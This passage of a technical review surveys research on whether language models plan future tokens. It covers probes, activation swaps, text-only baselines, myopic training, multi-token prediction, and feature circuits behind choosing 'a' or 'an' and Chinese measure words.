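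### Properties of a whole response

Dong and colleagues go furthest, since they look for properties of an entire response before the model has written any of it. They tested six:

| Property | The model's task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a user's instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps, up to eight |
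| Character choice | Add a sentence with a new animal to a story | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position fits the facts |

Dong and colleagues' main experiments covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and their base models. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units, and it read the activation from a single layer of the language model. They split each dataset 60:20:20 into training, validation and test examples, and searched for the best layer and probe size.

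For response length, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.80 to 0.85 in the chat models and 0.41 to 0.64 in the base models. For the number of reasoning steps, it was 0.67 to 0.82 in the chat models and 0.63 to 0.84 in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. The probes also worked on new datasets, though less well. When Dong and colleagues trained the length probes on one instruction dataset and tested them on another, the correlations fell to between 0.47 and 0.64 for chat models and between 0.23 and 0.35 for base models.

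Small probes were enough, with performance levelling off at about 16 hidden units for length and reasoning steps, 32 for animals and multiple-choice answers, and 8 for the last two properties. This partly answers the worry that the probe itself computes these properties, since a network with 16 hidden units has limited room to memorise.

Dong and colleagues also tried to prevent probes from using the first token as a shortcut. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either English or French, a probe can narrow down the answer by detecting the language. They therefore had the models write an explanation before the answer, so that the opening words would not reveal it. However, the prompt can still help predict the property being probed. A request for an essay gets a longer reply than a question about a capital city, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck than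 a squirrel. Without a baseline trained on the prompts, it is hard to tell how much the activations add. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a small gain over prompt features, which is a particular reason for doubt about "answer confidence".

Some of their data also came from later in the response. To get more examples, they cut responses off several tokens before the animal or chosen option appeared, and kept each cut version in the same training or test set as its original. If the reported scores include these examples, the scores partly measure how well a probe can predict a word from most of the sentence before it.

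Two further findings are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Probe scores improved after the first layers, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign of learned computation and not of simple correlation. But the scores have to rise whether or not the model plans. The initial vector at the last position of a prompt represents only one token, often the same one in every prompt, and attention brings in the rest of the prompt later. The models were also much worse than the probes at estimating their own response length or naming the animal in advance, but the probes had learned from labelled examples and the models had at most a few in the prompt.

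### Moving an animal between stories

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added the missing intervention. They took the first sentences of 1,000 short stories and asked each model to write one more sentence with a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600, and trained probes with 64 hidden units on the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3 8B, one of the models from the original study, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) The scores were near 0.6 in the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and below 0.5 in the other models.

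Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last position of the first prompt, at all layers, with those from the second. This carried over whatever the probes had read at that position. Yet the models wrote the second prompt's animal in under 10% of cases and kept their original animal in more than 70%, even in Llama-3 8B, where the swap worked best. Hanna and Ameisen did not run this test on the 32-billion-parameter model because their software did not support it.

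So the information at the last position was rarely enough to determine the animal, even where a probe could predict it well. This result counts against the fourth step for these probes, but it does not rule out a plan somewhere else. The rest of the prompt kept its original activations, which the model could still read through attention as it wrote. If several positions represented the squirrel, replacing one would leave the others in place. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features contribute to the choice, a strong effect would require changing all of them. The new animal might also fit the old story badly, because the prompt still contained the sentence about the garage, where a duck is unlikely to appear.

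Swapping the activations at every position in the prompt would trivially change the animal. But the same instruction follows the opening sentence in every prompt, so a researcher could swap the activations across the whole instruction and leave those on the opening sentence unchanged. If the other animal then appeared, the model would be using something it had computed after the opening sentence, though this could still be a general idea of the setting rather than a chosen animal.

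### A text-only control for stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with text, which the earlier studies had not done. They gave four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events in the 2,000 stories and gave each event one or more labels for what changed: something within a character, a relationship between characters, or the state of the story's world. Three human annotators checked 270 of the events, and a majority accepted 92% of them.

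Linear probes used the model's activation at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. Each label identifies the kind of event, not what happens in it. The text-only predictors used embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a text. One received a single embedding of the whole story so far, and the other received the average of the embeddings of its segments. In both cases, the text ended at exactly the character where the activation was taken. Jung and colleagues trained and tested the probes and the text-only predictors on the same stories, using the same procedure.

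They scored each predictor by average precision, which is high when it ranks the events that have a label above those that don't. These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels, along with the probe's lead over the better text predictor one event later:

| Model | Constant guess | Better text predictor | Activation probe | Probe's lead, next event | Probe's lead, two events ahead |
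|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 0.081 | 0.008 |

The probes did significantly better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma. If decodability alone were enough to show planning, Gemma would have planned most of a typical story. But the probes significantly beat both text predictors only for the next event, and from the fourth event onwards the text predictors were often slightly ahead. An unresolved quarrel in a story makes another event about relationships more likely, and a reader can see that from the text.

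The probes' lead over the text predictors for the next event is more interesting because it appeared in all four models, but it covers a short distance. The average gap between one event and the next was 344 characters, or around 60 words. The activation may also contain this information only because it helps to predict the next few tokens. The text predictors used particular embeddings and linear classifiers, and stronger ones might remove the remaining lead. Jung and colleagues are also careful not to conclude from a tie at longer distances that the model has no plan. A tie shows only that these probes found no sign of a plan beyond what the text predictors could match.

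### Steering with what the probe found

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the direction a probe had learned could change the stories. They made a steering vector from the weights of the probe that predicted whether the next event would involve relationships. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer, from the end of the prompt through every later token.

In OLMo this worked at the two highest of six strengths. At the lower of these, adding the vector raised the average share of relationship events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. A random vector of the same size lowered the share by about 7 points, so the effect was not just from disturbing the model in general. At the highest strength the changes were larger, but 7 of the 100 stories with the added vector contained no events.

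The direction therefore influences what OLMo writes. But the vector was present throughout the story, so it may have acted like a standing instruction to write about relationships. The experiment does not show that the activation at the end of one event normally determines the next event. The other two kinds of event also changed in frequency, so the vector's effect was not very specific.

Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, and its probe for relationship events improved more on a constant guess than OLMo's did. Yet steering Gemma failed in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. The three lowest strengths had no clear effect. At the fourth, adding the vector and subtracting it both reduced the share of relationship events, and most of the stories became incoherent. At the two highest strengths, none of the steered outputs contained a recognisable event. Jung and colleagues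 point out that two models are too few to explain the difference. Gemma may not use the direction the probe found, or the layer and steering method may have suited OLMo better.

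## Information kept for later or merely useful later

Probes can detect information about upcoming tokens in a model's activations, but they don't show why training on next-token prediction led the model to compute it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations. In *pre-caching*, training makes the model compute information at one position because it helps at later positions, even if it is useless for the current prediction. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

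For example, a model reading a word problem might add up the prices before it reaches the answer. This would be pre-caching, because the sum doesn't help it predict the remaining words of the question. The information that a text is a recipe would be a breadcrumb, because the model can use it to predict the next word and every later position can read it too.

### How later losses train earlier computations

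Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. The gradient describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A model uses the same weights at every position, but Wu and colleagues separate the training signal by treating each position $i$ as if it had its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient splits into two sums:

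$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{same position}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{cross-position}}$$

The same-position terms adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction made there. The cross-position terms adjust it to improve predictions at later positions, which depend on the activations at position $i$ through attention. Only the cross-position terms can reinforce a computation that doesn't help the prediction at its own position.

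Myopic training leaves the cross-position terms out. The model can still read earlier activations, but a loss at a later position no longer changes how the model computes them. Wu and colleagues call the resulting difference in loss the myopia gap:

$$\text{myopia gap} = \ell_{\text{myopic}} - \ell_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The formal definition of the gap compares the best losses that each kind of model can reach, and the experiments estimate the gap from trained models. A large gap means that pre-caching matters for the task, while breadcrumbs are nearly enough when the gap is small.

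An ordinary model might pre-cache even if the gap is small, because it might lose accuracy on some tokens and gain about as much on others. To check for this, Wu and colleagues train another model that reads all earlier activations from a frozen ordinary model. Nothing this model computes can affect later positions, so it can use its full capacity to predict the next token. The local myopia bonus is this model's lead over the ordinary model, and it estimates how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by helping later predictions.

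### Tasks that reward early computation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

The sine of $10x_n$ is never used at position $n$, but it may be used at any of the next ten positions. A model that pre-caches can compute each sine once, in its first layer, and then only add ten finished values at later positions, whereas a model that doesn't pre-cache must compute all ten sines together in its last layer.

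Ordinary training reduced the error, scaled by $p$, to between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. The error of myopic models stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answers zero would score 1.26. Even at $p = 0.01$, when there is about a 90% chance that a given sine won't be needed at any of the next ten positions, the ordinary model scored 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10.

Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary models computed the current sine in the first layer and combined the earlier sines in the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship.

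Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. The ordinary and myopic models both solved the easy problems and failed the hardest, but their accuracy differed on problems of intermediate difficulty. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% of the products exactly right, and the myopic model got 26%.

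Padding five-digit numbers to ten digits with meaningless zeros raised the ordinary model's accuracy on the hardest products in that test to 99%, but cut the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches the model to do useful computation while it reads the zeros. Myopic training doesn't reward that computation, and the longer input makes the relevant digits harder to find.

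### How much pre-caching ordinary text requires

These tasks show that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it, but predicting text may require it much less. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A model that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The local myopia bonus was just 0.02, which suggests that preparing for later tokens did very little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

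The myopic model was better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage and fell behind as the passage went on. Tests on longer passages might therefore show a larger gap.

Wu and colleagues also found that the gap in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They further trained models from the open-weight Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on ten million short passages, using either the ordinary or the myopic method. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

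This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because all the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect how well each size adapts to a new training rule. Even in the 410-million-parameter model, the same-position gradient was larger than the cross-position gradient throughout the original training, which means that predicting the next token influenced training more than helping later predictions did.

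*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it has no use. For example, a model that learns to look up rhyme sounds near the end of a line might also activate rhyme features at the line break, even without training pressure to prepare the rhyme there.

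They also found a much larger myopia gap. On simple children's stories, tiny myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. The two gaps are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues let a later loss train the weights through which attention reads earlier activations, while Rofin and colleagues block that signal as well. Rofin and colleagues' myopic models therefore get less help in learning to use context. Despite the difference in loss, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, which suggests that simple syntax does not depend on pre-caching.

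### Why a gap does not reveal a plan

The myopia gap measures the effect of a training pressure, averaged over many tokens. It doesn't identify a planned word, and pre-caching need not involve one. In another of Rofin and colleagues' tasks, a model reads random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". To do this, it first marks each token that comes directly after an "A". The marks don't help predict the next random token, so they require pre-caching or circuit sharing. Myopic models reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 99% for ordinary ones. But the marks record information about earlier text for later lookup, and a large gap on natural text could come mostly from stored information of this kind.

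A small gap does not rule out plans either. If a model planned only the rhymes in its poems, removing those plans would hardly change the average loss, because they would affect so few tokens.

The strict definition of planning does not require that information be kept specifically for later, because one of the words that prepare for the planned word may be the next token. In the sentence about financial records, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" immediately. Same-position gradients can train the model to form this representation, and the next position can then read it to produce "accountant". A myopic model could therefore, in principle, meet both criteria. The representation would be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' framework, but Hanna and Ameisen would call it planning.

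By contrast, a representation of "rabbit" at a line break does little to predict the next word, "His". If the model forms the representation there, pre-caching or circuit sharing probably explains why. The sines in the artificial task are the reverse of the "accountant" case, because the model computes them purely for later use but has no target word and writes nothing to prepare for one.

This difference also affects how to read an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Rofin and colleagues removed sparse-autoencoder features one at a time and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each following token $j$. For a feature active at position $i$, they computed

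$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

which is high when the feature mainly affects tokens after the next one. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the same activations. Features with a high $Q$ tended to contribute less to these maps, and Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The correlation is good evidence about what such maps usually pick up. But it covers 14,565 features, so a few planning features would barely affect it. A feature like "accountant" could also have a low $Q$ because it changes the next article ("a" or "an").

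### How teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan

Language models normally learn by *teacher forcing*, predicting each token of a training text from the correct earlier tokens rather than from their own predictions. Suppose a model fails to predict "an" in the sentence about financial records. The mistake raises its loss on that one token, but the training text then supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant" as if it had planned correctly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan backwards from a word.

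They draw on Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, who built a task that their models failed to learn under teacher forcing. The model is given a star-shaped graph, with several arms leaving a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Choosing the right arm requires looking ahead. After that, each node has only one way onward, so a model that is given the correct previous node can look up the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first step still trains it to plan, and a single token provides little training signal for learning to search a whole path.

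The models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to the end. Models that learned to write the path backwards from the goal did much better, because that order needs no foresight.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path during training, so the models had to predict all of it from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan take the successes as evidence that the cheat had caused the failure. However, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and that part of the difficulty comes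 from how the task is represented. The graph is also an extreme case, because each correct node completely determines the next. In ordinary text, earlier words rarely determine the next one completely, so the cheat should remove less of the pressure to plan.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) argues to the contrary that next-token training should in principle produce planning over a sequence, citing a mathematical equivalence between next-token prediction and models of whole sequences. In response to a similar argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan say that a perfect next-token predictor exists for any kind of text, but training may not find it.

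Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs, increases the pressure to plan. If the model writes "a" when the noun it was going to write needs "an", it has to continue from that mistake, and the result may earn a lower reward. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the mistake affects the reward. A reward for correct arithmetic, for example, would do little to encourage a model to plan whether to write "a" or "an".

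### Training models to predict further ahead

Another way to increase the pressure is to change what the model predicts. In *multi-token prediction*, a model learns to predict the next $k$ tokens from the same activation, through $k$ separate outputs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t,\,m}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad 1\le m\le k$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary training. With a larger $k$, information about a later token reduces the loss at the current position, so the same-position gradient rewards it directly.

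Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on star graphs with two arms. Models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. The models still wrote one token at a time when tested. To see whether the method helps only by blocking the Clever Hans cheat, they also used trees that branch at every step, where the cheat is impossible. On these trees, ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

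It also helped on logic puzzles that require values for many variables at once, where accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the gain was smaller, from 60% to 65%.

In a simplified two-layer model of the star task, Huang and colleagues found that the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the node before the goal. They also proved that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which ordinary training mixes with the second layer's. The model works backwards from the goal to choose its next step, much as the second criterion requires. Better scores alone wouldn't show this. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models trained with the extra prediction may still learn shortcuts.

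*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the model runs. Before writing certain tokens, the model feeds its final activations back in as input for several steps, so results from the top layer can return to the bottom layer without a written token. Training matches these steps to the tokens that follow. Accuracy on full-size Sudoku rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. It stayed at 12.5% with the same number of blank tokens, which give the model extra computation but no training to look ahead. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

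Looking ahead can make a model worse at predicting the next token. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off as *anticipation cost*, the increase in next-token loss divided by the gain in probes' accuracy at predicting later tokens. The paper compares several methods in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its own method, also called LightMTP, trains a model to predict its activations at later positions instead of the tokens there. The table gives each method's perplexity (a measure of next-token error per byte of text) and accuracy on Countdown when looking four positions ahead.

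| Training method | Next-token perplexity (lower is better) | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.683 | 46.4% |
| Meta's method, with an extra layer per token | 1.712 | 51.4% |
| Meta's method, with simple linear outputs | 1.698 | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek's method | 1.762 | 55.4% |
| LightMTP, one later activation | 1.684 | 55.5% |
| LightMTP, four later activations | 1.683 | 54.0% |

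The Meta and DeepSeek methods made next-token prediction worse, even though those models trained on 12% to 21% more text. LightMTP barely affected it, and its best version had an anticipation cost about a hundredth of DeepSeek's. How much looking ahead harms next-token prediction therefore depends heavily on the training method, at least at this size.

The Countdown games provide more direct evidence of foresight than anticipation cost, which relies on probes. Czinczoll and colleagues checked after each equation whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. Models trained with LightMTP, the Meta method, or the DeepSeek method kept the target reachable more often than the ordinary model, starting with the first equation.

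## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun: both criteria against local word statistics

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is about the shortest possible test of implicit planning, so researchers can trace it in detail. To meet both criteria, a representation of "accountant" on the word "is" must cause both the noun and the article before it. But a model might also get the article right from simple statistics about which words tend to follow which.

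### What correct articles can show

Next-token training rewards calibrated predictions, which give each token a probability equal to how often it really follows. Let $x$ be the text so far and $V$ the set of words that begin with a vowel sound. In correctly written English,

$$P(\text{an}\mid x)=\sum_{w\in V}P(\text{an},\,w\mid x).$$

The word $w$ need not be the noun. In "an experienced bookkeeper", it is "experienced". If a sentence continues with "an accountant" 50% of the time, "an auditor" 10%, "a bookkeeper" 20%, another phrase with "a" 10%, and no article 10%, a calibrated predictor assigns a probability of 60% to "an" and 30% to "a".

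The predictor has to produce these totals, but it doesn't have to represent the nouns that make them up. It could choose "an" just because that word usually follows descriptions of financial work, so correct articles alone don't show that it represents "accountant".

Wrong articles are also hard to interpret. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on about 10 million tokens of text. The word "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. They suggest that smaller models fall back on "a" because it is more common. But even a perfectly calibrated model would make "an" its top prediction less often than the word occurs. Wherever it gives "an" a probability of 30% and "a" 60%, its top prediction is "a", although "an" is correct three times in ten. A model can therefore have some information about the coming noun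 that does not show in its top prediction.

### Recall by model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of concrete objects. The right article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that ignored the description and always answered "a" would score 77%. They therefore report recall separately for each article, which is the share of cases requiring that article in which the model's top prediction was correct. Always answering "a" gives a recall of 100% for "a" and 0% for "an".

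The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did this. Recall of "an" rose steadily through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion, while recall of "a" was above 80% at every size. Each prompt began with one solved example, such as one about a biologist, because the models otherwise didn't reliably produce an article. Hanna and Ameisen drew these examples at random from the same dataset, so about three-quarters of them contained "a", which may have made the models more likely to choose it.

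Word frequency fully explains the two smallest models' results, and it could explain much of the success with "a" at every size. It can't explain why the largest model usually chose "an" when "an" was right, since "a" is the more common article. But this rules out only the articles' overall frequency as an explanation, because a learned association between financial work and "an" would produce the same recall.

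A second possible explanation for the failures is that the smaller models couldn't work out the noun. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by supplying the correct article and letting the models continue. Every model produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time, and those with more than 4 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time. This control is fairly weak, because the article narrows down the noun and a model might not work out the noun until it has read the article.

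The result was clearer for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", in which the verb has to agree with a number that the model must calculate. Given the correct verb, every model always wrote the correct number. Given the wrong verb, the smaller models still nearly always wrote the correct number, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". These models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

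By contrast, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is", whatever the answer to the subtraction. If these models had represented the right number before the verb, the incorrect verb could still override it.

### Removing and strengthening the noun's features

Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits to find out whether the larger models used the upcoming noun to choose the article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" that are active on the word "is" activate other features that promote the same word, which then activate features that promote "a" or "an". The "accountant" features appear to represent the word in any context, so they are not specific to planning. For the experiments, a program selected features that were active on "is" and either promoted the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing it.

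Hanna and Ameisen first measured how much of the prompt's total influence on the output passed through these features. The share was larger when a model correctly produced "an" than when it wrongly produced "a" for the same kind of noun. It was small in both cases, which they attribute to the many features that promote articles in general rather than "a" or "an" specifically.

They then set a model's planning features to zero in examples where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. In the "an" examples, removing the features lowered the probability of the correct article. Strengthening them raised it greatly, and slightly more in the larger models. Neither intervention had much effect in the "a" examples.

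This is much better evidence against a learned link from the description to the article. If the model chose "an" directly from "financial records", without involving the noun, removing the noun's features would not affect that choice. It is still not certain what the features represent, because the program may also have selected features for bookkeeping in general.

A fivefold increase is also a large disturbance, and Hanna and Ameisen applied it only to examples the model had got wrong. When a model strongly prefers the wrong article, almost any disturbance might shift some probability to the right one. They therefore repeated both interventions on equal numbers of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Multiplying the random features did not improve the models' choices, although removing them occasionally made the choices worse.

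The comparison suggests that general disturbance is unlikely to have caused the improvement. But the random features matched the planning features only in number, and most of the random ones probably had nothing to do with any noun. A more demanding test would be to strengthen the features for "banker" in the sentence about financial records and check whether the model switched to "a".

### Features that promote "an" directly

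The features for "accountant" might still raise the score of "an" only directly. Suppose feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and adds the vector $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Let $u_{\text{an}}$ be the unembedding vector for "an" and $\bar u$ the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary. Apart from a scaling factor, the feature's direct effect on the score of "an" along the residual stream is the dot product

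$$z_i\, d_i\cdot(u_{\text{an}}-\bar u).$$

If other features raised both articles, a small extra push of this kind would be enough to make "an" win.

Language models contain components that directly promote "an". Miller and Neo gave GPT-2 Large a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a". Setting one neuron's activation back to its value from the apple run recovered half of the lost difference between the two articles' scores. Restoring the neuron's whole layer recovered no more. The neuron's output vector had a far higher dot product with the vector for "an" than any other neuron's did.

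However, this neuron is active before "an" in all kinds of text, so it resembles the article features in Qwen3 more than the features for "accountant". Miller and Neo did not establish how the word "apple" leads the neuron to activate, which is the step that matters for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the direct route by freezing the other features. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and strengthening them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features. This is the most informative of their controls because the two mechanisms it separates would produce the same article and noun. It does not show that the features labelled "a" or "an" were the ones that mattered, since the test froze every other feature at once.

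They found further evidence against the direct route by steering models with the same noun features in fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which would be surprising if the features strongly promoted the articles. In the stories, then, the features met the first criterion but usually not the second. They may affect the article only where the sentence already calls for one, as it does after "Someone who handles financial records is".

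### Treating the phrase as one unit

Hanna and Ameisen also use the sentences about animals to control for the possibility that models store "an accountant" as one long word. They generated 360 of these sentences from pairs of numbers up to nine and a list of ten animals.

Here the change came at a smaller model size than it did for articles. The 8-billion-parameter model and the larger ones always chose "is" when one animal was left. The 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance on these cases, and the two smallest mostly failed. Features for "1" were active before the verb and activated features that promote "is". Removing them made "is" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Freezing the other features again weakened these effects, but by less than for "an".

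The result makes stored phrases an unlikely general explanation, but a model could still choose a singular verb because only one animal is left, then calculate the number separately when it reaches that position. The features for "1" might represent the quantity that determines the verb without helping to produce the numeral. Features for larger numbers were also much scarcer, especially above three. Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the models lack them or the transcoders failed to find them.

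### Why the effects appear only for the rarer form

Interventions on planning features changed predictions of "an" and "is" but hardly affected "a" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter most when a model has to go against its prior expectation. GPT-2 Large shows a similar pattern on the apple-tree prompt, where its prediction moved towards "a" through successive layers, then shifted sharply towards "an" at the layer with the "an" neuron.

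A simple calculation shows how far a default preference could explain the difference. Let $b$ be the lead that "a" has before the model takes the noun into account, and let $s$ be the noun's push towards "an":

$$\log\frac{P(\text{an})}{P(\text{a})}=-b+s.$$

Suppose, for example, that $b=3$ and that the probabilities of "a" and "an" are rescaled to sum to 1. If "accountant" contributes $s=5$, "an" has a probability of 88%, which falls to 5% when the noun's features are removed. If "banker" contributes $s=-2$, "a" has a probability of 99%, which falls only to 95%. An experiment that measures changes in probability would then detect planning for "accountant" and almost miss it for "banker", even if the model used both nouns in the same way.

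The models had roughly as many planning features for "a" nouns as for "an" nouns, which fits this account. But the account does not explain why strengthening the features failed to help where a model had wrongly written "an" before a noun like "banker", since those cases left plenty of room for improvement. A one-sided rule would fit both findings. The noun's features would push the model towards "an" if the noun begins with a vowel sound and otherwise do nothing, so the model would write "a" by default. Under that rule, "an accountant" would satisfy the second criterion but "a banker" would not, although the model represents the noun in advance in both cases.

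### Partly formed circuits in mid-sized models

The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a" where they needed "an". Strengthening their planning features substantially improved their choices, so the connection from the noun to the article must already work to some extent. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits "nascent" and counted active planning features to find where the circuits fail.

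The two smallest models had very few such features in any "an" example. The mid-sized models had many when they chose correctly and noticeably fewer when they didn't, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models seem to fail partly because they do not activate the noun strongly enough before the article. But this evidence is only correlational, and descriptions that were harder for those models might explain both the missing features and the wrong article. The largest model's remaining errors must have some other cause.

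Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also affected the results, though not always in the same direction. Hanna and Ameisen compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions had consistently higher recall of "an". On the animal sentences, only the instruction-tuned models reached high recall of "is", although the base versions also produced the right number when given the wrong verb. They attribute these differences to the training data, since descriptions resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

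### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The Spanish experiment used 411 nouns, 223 with the masculine article "el" and 188 with the feminine "la". Recall of "el" was high at all model sizes, but recall of "la" never rose above 60%. Removing or strengthening planning features had little effect, mainly because Hanna and Ameisen found few of them, even after searching for both the Spanish noun and its English translation. They suspect that Qwen3 is too weak in Spanish for a fair test. An English-based feature for "octopus" would also lack the grammatical gender that determines the choice between "el" and "la".

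The experiment was more successful in Chinese. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "four head of cattle", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that break off before the measure word, including one about a bird singing in a cage. They then weakened the model's features for the expected noun, strengthened those for the noun from another sentence, and checked whether the model switched to the other noun's measure word.

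The swap succeeded in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and at most 52.2% in the larger ones. The swap is a harder test than multiplying the "accountant" features by five, because it has to produce one particular measure word out of many. The percentages are less precise than they look, because ten sentences yield only 90 ordered pairs, which share the same few nouns.

When Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, the swaps still had about half their effect. The direct route therefore explains much more for measure words than for "an". They think this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for cattle also promotes the word for "head". The circuits often contained features that promote measure words in general, but features for one specific measure word were less common.

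### The sound of the coming word

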